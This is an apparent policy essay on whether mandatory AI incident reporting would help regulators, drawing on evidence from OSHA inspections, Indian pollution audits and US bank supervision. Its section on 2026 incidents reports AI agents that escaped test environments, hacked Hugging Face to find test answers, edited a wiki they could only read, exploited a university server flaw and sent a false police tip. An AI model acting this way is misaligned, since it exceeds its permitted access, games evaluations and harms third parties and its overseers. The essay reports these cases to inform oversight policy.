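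Groups of officials can also fail to use information that their members have. Metzger, Svoronos and Khan (2020), in *Policy Decisions and Evidence Use among Civil Servants*, gave civil servants in Pakistan a task to do individually and then in small groups. The groups did not perform significantly better than the individuals, although they could have done so by making better use of what each member knew. An AI office would probably have the same difficulty, because the person who understands a biology test is unlikely to also know what the agency can legally do about the result.

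### Choosing where to inspect

Regulators also use information to decide where to send their inspectors. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA drew up a yearly list of workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect.

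*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this lottery to compare similar workplaces that OSHA did and did not pick. The sample contained 16,141 cases from the lists for 2001 to 2010. Each inspection led to an estimated 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

They then used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have inspected instead. One method ranked workplaces by how many injuries an inspection would probably prevent, and would have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Ranking workplaces by how many injuries they would probably have did nearly as well. Johnson and colleagues value the gain at up to $850 million over the decade.

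The models relied heavily on information OSHA already held, such as each workplace's past injuries, size, industry and inspection history. Most of the improvement would therefore have come from analysing existing reports better, without asking employers for more. This supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on expertise, but also shows that an agency can collect data for years without making full use of it.

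These figures have limitations. OSHA did not try the new methods, so the estimated gains from better targeting come from a simulation. Johnson and colleagues had no later injury data for 15% of their cases, and the rest of the data came from employers, who might underreport injuries after a visit to avoid another visit. To limit this problem, the researchers focused on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which employers tend to report more accurately.

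Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports a weaker result from the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. An inspection reduced serious injuries by only 4%, or 0.8 injuries, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate is low partly because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces in the comparison group, but a simple correction for those visits would raise it only to about 5%, well below 9%.

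Even the lower figure, if real, would make the inspections good value. Johnson and colleagues estimate the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of them is worth about $43,000. An inspection cost OSHA roughly $3,400, not counting what the employer then spent on safety.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat seems to point the other way. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a random group of factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The sample contained 960 plants, of which 481 got the extra inspections, according to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

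The extra visits did little because the researchers had required the regulator to assign them at random. When officials could choose, they inspected half the plants less than once a year and visited some of those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The inspectors already knew where most of the worst polluters were. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the same researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that inspectors found no more plants emitting over five times the legal limit in the group with extra visits than in the other group.

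Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Kang and Silveira's model of water pollution enforcement in California suggests that if regulators could not tailor penalties to each polluter, enforcement would cost more and the most harmful polluters would comply less. Both results depend on the researchers' models of how regulators and companies behave, as well as on what they observed.

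The Gujarat experiment is weak evidence against informing regulators, because the extra inspections failed by not using what officials knew. Duflo and colleagues also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions and that the regulator's information was poor, since a couple of half-hour checks can't show what a factory emits over a year.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that requiring the same report from everyone on a fixed schedule would change much. California's quarterly summaries are somewhat like the random inspections, because they arrive whether or not officials suspect anything. The EU's AI Office can follow up a suspicion by requesting documents or testing a model. But Gujarat's officials had a good idea of which plants to suspect, and a new AI regulator may not know which developers to investigate first.

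### Acting on what inspectors find

Gujarat's regulator also had trouble using its powers. It could close a factory or cut off its utilities, but it generally punished only extreme violations. The Microeconomic Insights summary compares this to impounding the car of one in a hundred speeding drivers. A typical plant had little to fear even from daily inspections. Most plants had already installed equipment that would have cut their pollution sharply, but the extra visits led few of them to use it.

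The researchers recommend penalties that are milder but more certain, such as a tax on emissions, along with monitors that send readings straight to the regulator. They also note that the pollution limits were based on the assumption that an inspector would take the measurements in person, so it was unclear whether officials could legally penalise a factory based on the new readings. An AI agency could face the same problem if a statute let it collect test results but did not say what it could do with them.

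Callen, Gulzar and colleagues studied whether senior officials in Punjab, Pakistan, act on inspection data. Their sample covered 850 health facilities in 35 districts, according to J-PAL's *Personalities and Public Sector Performance in Pakistan*. The government gave health inspectors a smartphone app that sent their reports to senior officials in real time. Each report had to include a time, a location and photographs, which made it harder to fake a visit.

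*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) reports mixed results. After six months the app had led inspectors to visit rural clinics 104% more often. After a year the increase was 43.8% and no longer statistically significant. The study found no clear evidence that the extra inspections improved general staff attendance.

When a dashboard highlighted the worst clinics to supervisors, doctors' attendance rose by 75%. In an earlier version of the paper, Callen and colleagues reported a rise of 18.1 percentage points from a starting level of only 24.5%, so more than half the doctors were still absent. Supervisors had presumably already heard that absence was common, but the dashboard identified particular clinics they could deal with.

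Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied what happened to American savings banks, or thrifts, when the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised them in five southern and south-western states suddenly moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. Only two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

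Regulation did not change, so Kandrac and Schlusche could separate the effect of supervision from that of the rules. They concentrated on federally chartered thrifts, which faced the same rules across the country. Thrifts in the affected district increased risky property investments by about 7 percentage points as a share of their assets. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. Comparable commercial banks under a different supervisor showed no such pattern, so the local economy is unlikely to explain the changes.

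In the version published in 2021, Kandrac and Schlusche report that the extra risk made the thrifts more likely to fail and that officials took longer to close insolvent ones. Both effects made the failures more expensive for taxpayers. In 1986, according to their slides, the national regulator brought in 250 staff from other districts for an intensive six-week effort. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

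This is good evidence that supervision works, but it doesn't isolate the value of information. Examiners checked the thrifts' books for breaches of technical rules and had no authority to demand corrections, while supervisors judged the quality of loans and pressed boards of directors to fix problems. After the move, examinations fell sharply and almost no supervisors remained. The damage could have come from officials knowing less, from having nobody to act on what they knew, or from thrifts realising that nobody was watching.

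If thrifts behaved better because somebody was watching, gathering information can help the public even when it doesn't change any official's decision. AI developers might be more careful with an internal model if they had to describe their precautions to an expert who could ask hard questions. Filling in a form that nobody reads carefully is less likely to have this effect.

The episode is also an example of an agency that struggled because it had lost its experienced staff, which Winter and Bullock's argument lacked. The bank's president had warned before the move that supervision required skills "not routinely available in any job market". Normal oversight took about two years to return, partly because of federal staff cuts. In the meantime, the agency could borrow experienced people from other districts, but a government that suddenly needed AI supervisors would have no similar reserve.

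### A few AI companies and little track record

OSHA's gains came from choosing better which of thousands of workplaces to inspect. An agency could inspect all of the five or so leading AI developers, so choosing which companies to visit matters much less. It would still have to decide which models and incidents to examine closely. Staffing should also be manageable, since an AI office with twenty capable staff could assign four to each developer. During the later years of the savings and loan crisis, by comparison, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

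A bigger obstacle is that AI catastrophes have no track record comparable to the years of injury records that let Johnson and colleagues predict injuries. Past harm can be a poor guide even in ordinary workplaces. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), a commentary from a University of Pennsylvania research project, warned that targeting by injury rate alone misses dangerous firms that report their injuries inaccurately or expose workers to hazards that have not yet caused serious harm.

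The Pennsylvania researchers suspected that financial trouble and breaches of other rules would be better warning signs. An AI agency could look for similar signs, such as missed reporting deadlines or a sudden loss of safety staff, and collect reports of near misses. Nobody has shown that any of these predicts a catastrophe, so officials would have to treat them only as reasons to ask questions.

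The savings banks are probably the closest parallel to AI developers, because they too were taking unfamiliar risks. Congress had only recently allowed them to make many of the property investments that got them into trouble. But a competent supervisor could recognise a bad property loan and had plenty of past loans to learn from. Experts have much less experience in judging whether an AI model will evade its developer's control. Careful supervision of AI companies might therefore prevent sloppy management more reliably than it prevents the gravest dangers.

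Information should help most where officials have a cheap and familiar remedy. For example, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. An agency that received such a report early could warn other developers to check their own test set-ups. Like the tax reminders in Brazil, the warning would cost little and few people would object to it. Deciding whether to halt a model is harder, because officials cannot learn from a randomised trial whether a halt would prevent a disaster or merely delay a useful product.

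Officials can use some legal powers more easily than others. The FRONTIER Act's proposed power to suspend a model is more like closing a factory than taxing its emissions, and Gujarat's experience suggests that officials may save such a power for the most extreme cases. The European Commission also has milder options, so it may find it easier to respond to a moderately worrying report.

Reports also have to identify a particular problem and reach someone who can use them. California's annual incident report will not name the companies involved, so a legislator who reads only that report will know less about where to act than the health supervisors in Punjab did.

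Finally, officials have to want what the information would help them achieve. Brazilian mayors wanted more tax revenue, and Punjab's supervisors had no obvious reason to protect absent doctors. A government that hopes its AI companies will beat foreign rivals may be less receptive to evidence that one of them should slow down. The agencies in Brazil and Gujarat also chose to work with researchers, so they may have been more interested in evidence than most agencies are.

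Governments could try to measure whether AI reporting improves their decisions, but they will not get evidence as good as OSHA's. They would learn almost nothing from a lottery among five developers. They could at least record what officials planned to do before reading a report and what they did afterwards, to see whether the reports were changing any decisions.

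## Whether reports are true, complete and usable

A report can improve a government decision only if it is accurate and officials can understand it. Companies may hide what they know, avoid finding out, fall outside the rules, or send more than officials can read. Researchers have studied each of these problems in other industries, and a series of incidents in 2026 gives some early evidence about AI.

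### Why companies keep quiet, and why some talk

Companies in the same industry often share an interest in staying silent, because a regulator can use information from one of them to write a rule for all of them. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two companies, each of which can stay silent or talk to the regulator. These are one company's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

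| | Rival stays silent | Rival talks |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays silent | 10 | 0 |
| Company talks | 8 | 6 |

If each company expects the other to stay silent, both do, because each gets 10 by staying silent and only 8 by talking. But if one company would get 11 for being the only one to talk, perhaps because a new rule would cost its rival more, it does better by talking whatever the rival does. A rival that expects this will talk too. If the company would get only 9, a regulator might make up the difference by treating it more favourably. Even a mistaken suspicion that the other company is about to talk can be enough to make a company talk.

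Something like this happened in the 1970s. Makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, but S.C. Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them. It had developed a water-based alternative twenty years earlier and used CFCs in only a small share of its products, so a ban would hurt it less than its competitors. The announcement also showed officials that a ban was feasible.

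Companies that share information with regulators may suffer for it. A former executive of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that competitors sometimes tried to hold up the firm's new construction projects after it had cooperated with regulators. Officials can protect a source by keeping its name secret and confirming the information elsewhere before they use it. They can also approach a company's employees, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it investigated tobacco, or make it clear that a rule is coming anyway, so that the company gains by helping to shape it.

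Secrecy would protect an AI company less well, because with about five leading developers, the others could probably guess which one had talked. But a safety rule would cost some developers more than others, so some may gain from stricter rules. One disclosure can also lead to another. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic then searched its own records and published what it found, though it may have searched simply because it wanted to know.

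A reporting law adds a penalty for failing to report. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the law's upper tier, so the embarrassment of being caught may deter companies more than the fine does.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

A false report is harder to spot than a missing one. Governments often rely on private auditors to catch false reports, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors in Gujarat produced many themselves.

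The state required its more polluting plants to have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably took no measurements at all.

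Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, with most of them just under it. Independent engineers took their own readings and found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. At about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

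These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some of them worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from picking better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

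American plans to audit AI companies carry a similar risk, because the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord both let the company choose its auditor. A government could instead assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have CAISI repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would help less if only two or three firms were qualified.

The auditors' accuracy would also be harder to check, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Rechecks would work best for plain facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it listed or had its monitoring switched on.

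### When a company would rather not know

An honest report is of little use if the company has avoided finding out about the danger. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a duty to disclose can make companies less likely to look for risks.

Suppose a safety test costs a company 3, and good and bad results are equally likely. Publishing a good result would raise its profits by 10, and publishing a bad one would lower them by 8. If the company can bury a bad result at no cost, the test is worth 5 on average, so the company runs it. If it must publish either result, the test is worth only 1, less than it costs, so the company doesn't run it.

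In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers are wary of a company that discloses nothing, but they can't tell whether it found something bad or never looked. Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better for the public. Compulsory disclosure brings out the bad news that companies already have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to run more tests but publish only the good results.

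The model is about customers, who will never see the confidential summaries that developers send to California. But a developer that expects a bad result to lead to stricter rules or a lawsuit has much the same reason not to look for one. In the model, the choice of disclosure rule stops mattering if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, because customers who always get compensation don't mind the risk. Full liability would not help much with a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

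Governments could remedy this by requiring developers to test as well as report. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough. For example, American rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Experts understand AI testing much less well than bicycle brakes, so a list of compulsory AI tests would probably leave bigger gaps.

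It might be easier to require companies to search the records they already have. Anthropic's break-ins began in April 2026, but the company did not start reviewing the transcripts until 23 July. If developers had been required to check every month whether a model under test had reached the internet, Anthropic could have found the first cases much sooner.

### Models that officials don't know about

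Reporting laws cover only certain models and uses, and officials may not be able to tell when a company has left something out. Kwon and Casper point out that this problem is circular. A regulator can't demand documents about an internal model until it knows that the law covers the model, but coverage may depend on how much computing power the company used to train the model and what the company uses it for, which only the company knows.

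Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is more than any state can ask for. But the department would first have to work out which developers to ask. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving outsiders access, so a company could use the model internally for years without breaking the ban.

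State laws are vague about internal use too. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Internal models also change gradually. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. Each change may look trivial, and the company decides when the changes together require disclosure. The next quarterly summary may describe an outdated version of the model.

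Officials will learn from New York's filing requirement who the large developers are, but not what models they have. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests a register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large each model was, what data they had trained it on, how they had tested it and what they knew about its risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard, but could face penalties for false or incomplete answers.

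Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Developers who didn't register would therefore lose sales. The government could also quickly stop the sale of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

This is a good way to find models that are on sale, including foreign ones. But the scheme applies to developers that want to deploy a model in the country, and a model used only by its maker's staff has no buyer to check it. To cover such models, a government could require registration as soon as a training run passed a certain size, as the abandoned BIS rule would have done. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, though they accept that officials would find this hard to verify. They also consider a limit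 based on how much computing power a company uses to run the model. Officials could measure that more easily, but it might not reflect how dangerous the model is.

### Too much to read

Companies can also mislead a regulator by telling it too much. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2011) describes how this happens when American agencies write rules. An agency must consider every comment it receives, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency has ignored a detailed objection. The law doesn't limit the length of comments, so companies have an incentive to submit as much as they can. In one case, the record ran to more than 10,000 pages.

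Campaign groups with little money can't keep up and drop out, which leaves the agency with only the industry's version of the facts. Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen without bribery, and even when officials disagree with the industry. Among other remedies, Wagner proposes page limits like those appeal courts impose on lawyers.

An agency doesn't have to answer every point in a safety report, as it does with comments on a proposed rule, but its staff still have to spend time reading the report. Confidentiality may make that reading harder, because outside experts can't help officials find the important parts.

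Suspicious-transaction reports from banks in the United States are an example of over-reporting. Banks must file these reports, and they risk heavy penalties for missing a suspicious transaction but very little for reporting too many. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that they had filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement contacted the bank about a median of roughly 4% of its reports. This probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The banks also had an interest in showing that the system was wasteful.

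AI regulators could end up in the same position if they punished every omission and asked for a report of every near miss. AI agents act quickly and in large numbers, so a single failure can produce thousands of separate events. A sensible rule would require the company to submit one short report on the whole failure and keep the detailed records in case officials wanted them.

### The incidents of 2026

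The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get out of its test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions.

Officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) that the European Commission heard about this attack and Anthropic's three break-ins before the public did. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, but both companies knew its enforcement powers would begin within days.

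In another, less reassuring OpenAI case, thousands of agents left answers and hints for one another on a German software developers' wiki between 11 May and 2 July. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

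The researchers published their findings on 4 September. Three days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived after 4 September, officials could already have read about the incident on the researchers' website.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, some on American government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case in which a model ran into an error while using a university's online tool, found a flaw in the server and exploited it to finish its calculations. OpenAI had confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break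 into government websites*.

The best-documented delay concerns a false tip about an unsolved murder, which a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police in the week of 9 October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The company took 72 days to discover the tip and no more than 11 to report it, so a shorter legal deadline for reporting would have removed only a small part of the delay.

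The police had the tip all along, but their system had marked it as spam. The model had also left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had little chance of tracing the tip to Anthropic.

These cases suggest that failing to look is a bigger problem than concealment. But this evidence is biased, because nobody outside a company would know about an incident it had successfully concealed.

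Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in about 141,000 test records, or one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts found four, or one in 120 million. The larger search presumably included far more routine work, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the models had become safer. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which is more useful to know than either rate. California's first official figures are not due until 2027.

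### What counts as an incident

It is unclear how much of this the companies had to report under European law. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

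*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the act applies to tests at all. The act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists think the act does not cover the July incidents, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, is clearer. Kwon and Casper read it as requiring companies to report incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model.

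A definition based on harm is a poor fit for an early-warning system. A model that breaks into a company's computers and does no damage may be just as worrying as one that deletes the customer records, because the next break-in may cause harm.

California's definition of an incident would probably have excluded all of these cases. Trump administration officials said on 9 October that they were now requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. The Business Times reports that Anthropic told the White House that day about incidents it had discovered in late September.

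### Who reads the reports

The number of reports should be manageable for now. If five large developers each send California a summary every three months, its Office of Emergency Services will receive 20 a year, which one or two people could read carefully. But those readers may not understand the summaries, because the office mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes and will not see the underlying test data.

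The AI Office has more people. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had over 125 staff, though many of them work on other things, such as supporting AI research and industry. At least some staff appear to review what companies send. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission decided that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of the July incidents were not good enough, and asked for more information about security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

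Hadfield thinks hiring technical staff will not be enough, because the companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models and no established science predicts how a new model will behave. Hadfield would therefore use the register to train officials. They would see disclosures from every developer and could compare them, which would give them an advantage over any single company's staff. Winter and Bullock hold a similar view, that agencies learn by practice.

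In America, the officials with the most relevant skills may not see the reports. CAISI, which tests models, has no legal right to the states' reports. In California, reports go to the state's emergency office, which does not test models. California has the power to share incident reports, and it would make sense for it to send them to CAISI routinely.

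## Whether companies benefit as well as the public

Developers bear most of the burden of reporting, which takes staff time and creates a risk that somebody will use the reports against them. Bullock nevertheless expects a more capable government to benefit AI companies as well as the public in the long term. If so, companies should welcome reporting laws. But economists have long argued that a regulated company can profit from its regulator's ignorance, which gives it a reason to resist such laws.

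### A prepared government

Bullock's main reason for thinking companies could benefit is political. If rapid progress in AI leads the public to demand regulation, companies might prefer a government that can respond in a competent and targeted way. Officials who don't know which models are dangerous may restrict all of them instead of only the dangerous ones.

This argument assumes that the government would regulate anyway. A company that expects legislators to do nothing, or thinks it can talk them out of acting, gains little if they are better informed. The argument also assumes that officials under pressure will use what they know. After a serious accident, a politician may find it politically safer to suspend every model than to explain why most are still on sale.

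Winter and Bullock also expect a practised agency to keep company secrets safer. The abandoned BIS rule gives some idea of how much an agency might have to learn. Under the rule, companies would have emailed their quarterly notices to the government. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned that email was a poor way to send sensitive details of AI models. If a company encrypts an attachment and sends the password in a separate email, anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. SIIA suggested something like the online portal that another federal agency uses to collect statements about software security. BIS had not yet said how companies should submit their detailed answers, so it could easily have taken this advice.

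When an agency learns to handle companies' secrets through practice, the first companies to report deal with its least experienced officials. They benefit only if the agency improves before it receives their most valuable information, and only if it remains responsible for the work. The companies that answered the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey in 2024 took this early risk, but they will probably see little of the benefit now that the bureau has dropped its reporting rule.

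The government could offer companies security advice in return. Winter and Bullock point out that it has decades of experience in protecting classified information and vetting staff, and that its intelligence agencies may know what foreign governments are trying to steal. Officials could give a developer better advice if they knew how it guarded its model weights, but they could share much of what they know without a reporting law.

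### Learning from other developers

Kolt and colleagues want some reports to go to other developers as well as to the government. Developers would tell one another about risks, incidents and safeguards, but would tell only the government how they designed and trained their models. Kolt and colleagues propose a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contributed information would receive any. A company that had found a way to stop customers misusing its models could share the method and learn about its rivals' accidents in exchange.

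Some of this information would be valuable to other developers. For example, any other developer using the outside partner whose tests led to Anthropic's break-ins would have wanted to know about them. But safety information is hard to separate from commercial information. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a new technique for making a model behave as intended can be both a safeguard and a product improvement. A company that led the field in safety research might therefore give away more than it received.

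Sharing could also save computing power. Ball lists tasks that only a frontier developer can lead, such as checking training data for security flaws and making models harder to trick into misbehaving. Most of them require research and use some of a company's limited computing power, so it is somewhat wasteful for every company to do them separately. This is one reason Ball wants an intermediary through which companies could share information without breaking competition law.

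Winter and Bullock mention a simpler solution, in which the government declares that sharing certain kinds of safety information does not break competition law. Companies could then learn from one another without reporting anything to officials, so the benefit of shared lessons is a weaker argument for reporting laws than it first appears.

Kolt and colleagues also say that a report could reveal a developer's trade secrets, damage its reputation or help somebody sue it, and that a developer may not want to take these risks unless its rivals do too. They suggest removing names from the reports that other developers see, although the tests described in a report may reveal which developer wrote it. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

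For lawsuits, they propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability arising from the information those companies report. This would benefit the companies, but people harmed by an AI model could lose useful evidence. A narrower rule might keep the report itself out of court but let victims prove the same facts in other ways.

Mandatory reporting helps a careful company most when its rivals are careless. A developer that spends months testing a model may lose customers to one that releases a similar model untested. Kolt and colleagues think that requiring developers to report test results would discourage them from rushing and push the less cautious ones to invest more in safety. That would reduce the careful company's disadvantage. This is probably the most convincing of the proposed benefits, because a company cannot get it by reporting voluntarily. But it depends on what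 the law requires, and a careless rival could satisfy California's law with a vague safety framework.

### One standard, and public trust

Many companies would like a single national set of rules. According to The Hill, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, called state-by-state AI regulation a "compliance nightmare" and suggested voluntary, industry-led standards. SIIA wanted BIS to go further and align its questions with foreign requirements, including the European code of practice, so companies would not have to do the same work twice.

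In April 2026 Winter and Bullock described worries about conflicting state rules on frontier development as almost purely hypothetical. Illinois has since added a third state law, but the three are similar enough that a developer could write one framework for all of them and meet the shortest deadline. A federal law that replaced the state laws would save companies some duplication, but it would do so even if the federal government received no new information.

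Reporting might also make the public trust AI companies more. Kolt and colleagues expect it to help outside experts check developers' claims about the safety of their models. A good result from an independent expert should reassure customers more than the company's own advertising. Published audits might provide this reassurance if people believe the auditors, but confidential reports can't do so directly because customers never see them. A company with bad results would presumably lose trust, which is good for the public but not for that company.

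### Profiting from a regulator's ignorance

An information rent is the gain a regulated company makes because it knows something the regulator does not. Suppose a regulator decides what a water company may charge, and only the company knows whether each unit of water costs it 4 or 6 to supply. If the regulator lets it charge whatever cost it reports, a company with costs of 4 will report 6. On 100 units, it makes 200 more than it needs to stay in business. It would lose this rent if the regulator found out its true costs.

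Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for a regulator in this position. The regulator should base prices and subsidies on the cost that the company reports, and set them so that the company never makes a loss and never gains by lying. In the water example, the regulator could let a company that reports high costs sell only 60 units. A low-cost company could then make only 120 by lying, so a profit of 120 is enough to persuade it to tell the truth, and the rent falls by 80. But if the company's costs are high, its customers go without 40 units of water.

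The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), which explains why Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, describes this as a balance between the company's efficiency and the value to society of taking away its rents. It also recounts a 1979 proposal by the economists Loeb and Magat. Under favourable assumptions, a regulator who did not know a company's costs could still get efficient prices by, in effect, letting the company keep the whole gain to society. The regulator's ignorance would then cause no inefficiency, but the public would not benefit.

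Governments do not set the price of AI models, so the theory applies only by analogy. The closest parallel to price is probably the cost of safety measures. Suppose a developer could protect its model weights against foreign spies for $10 million a year. If it persuades legislators that this would cost $100 million, they may drop the requirement, saving the company $10 million a year. California's reporting rules do not require developers to report costs, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and keep this advantage, which may be one reason some companies find such laws tolerable.

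### The worked example from the company's side

A company can also profit if the government does not know that its model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the government had to permit or restrict a model, and a report flagged 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose a restriction always costs the developer 30 in lost sales.

| Government's estimate of the chance of danger | Decision without a report | Developer's expected cost if its model is safe | Developer's expected cost if its model is dangerous |
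|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Permit | 0 without a report, 3 with one | 0 without a report, 27 with one |
| 30% | Restrict | 30 without a report, 3 with one | 30 without a report, 27 with one |

If the model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the government permits it without a report, so the developer of a safe model loses nothing. Reporting raises that developer's expected loss to 3, because the report has a one-in-ten chance of flagging the model by mistake. At 30%, a government without a report restricts the model, because permitting it has an expected loss to society of 30 and restricting it has one of 21. Reporting then gives the developer of a safe model a good chance of being allowed to sell it, and cuts its expected loss from 30 to 3. Without a report, the government switches from permitting to restricting at about 23%.

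Reporting leaves the developer of a dangerous model much worse off at 20%. At 30%, the developer gains a little, because the report misses one dangerous model in ten.

This largely reconciles the two theories. In the example, information rents arise when the government permits models by default, and Winter and Bullock's benefits arise when it restricts them by default. American governments currently permit nearly all models, so reporting probably makes even the developer of a safe model worse off. The public gains under either default, even after counting the safe models that the government restricts by mistake.

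Bullock's argument is about the long term, so it depends on how likely a company thinks the government is to change its mind. Suppose the estimate is 20% today but may rise to 30% before the government decides. A developer that is sure its model is safe should prefer a reporting law if it thinks the chance of that rise is more than 10%, while one that knows its model is dangerous should prefer the law only if it thinks the chance is more than 90%. Most developers are unsure whether their model is dangerous. One that thinks there is a 20% chance that it is has an expected cost of 7.8 with reporting, so it should support the law if it puts the chance of the rise at more than 26%.

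A company might therefore support reporting because it is confident in its models or because it expects a crackdown, and legislators cannot tell which from its support alone.

The argument is weaker if the public panics. If the government's estimate rises above about 73%, it will restrict even a model with a clean report, so reporting will no longer help any developer. Winter and Bullock could reply that a government that has received several years of reports is less likely to panic. That seems plausible, but only if officials trust the reports, and a disaster that the reports had failed to predict would badly damage that trust.

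### Emails and working hours

Winter and Bullock compare the BIS rule to an occasional email. The comparison covers the notification but leaves out the work of writing the report, in which companies answer the bureau's questions.

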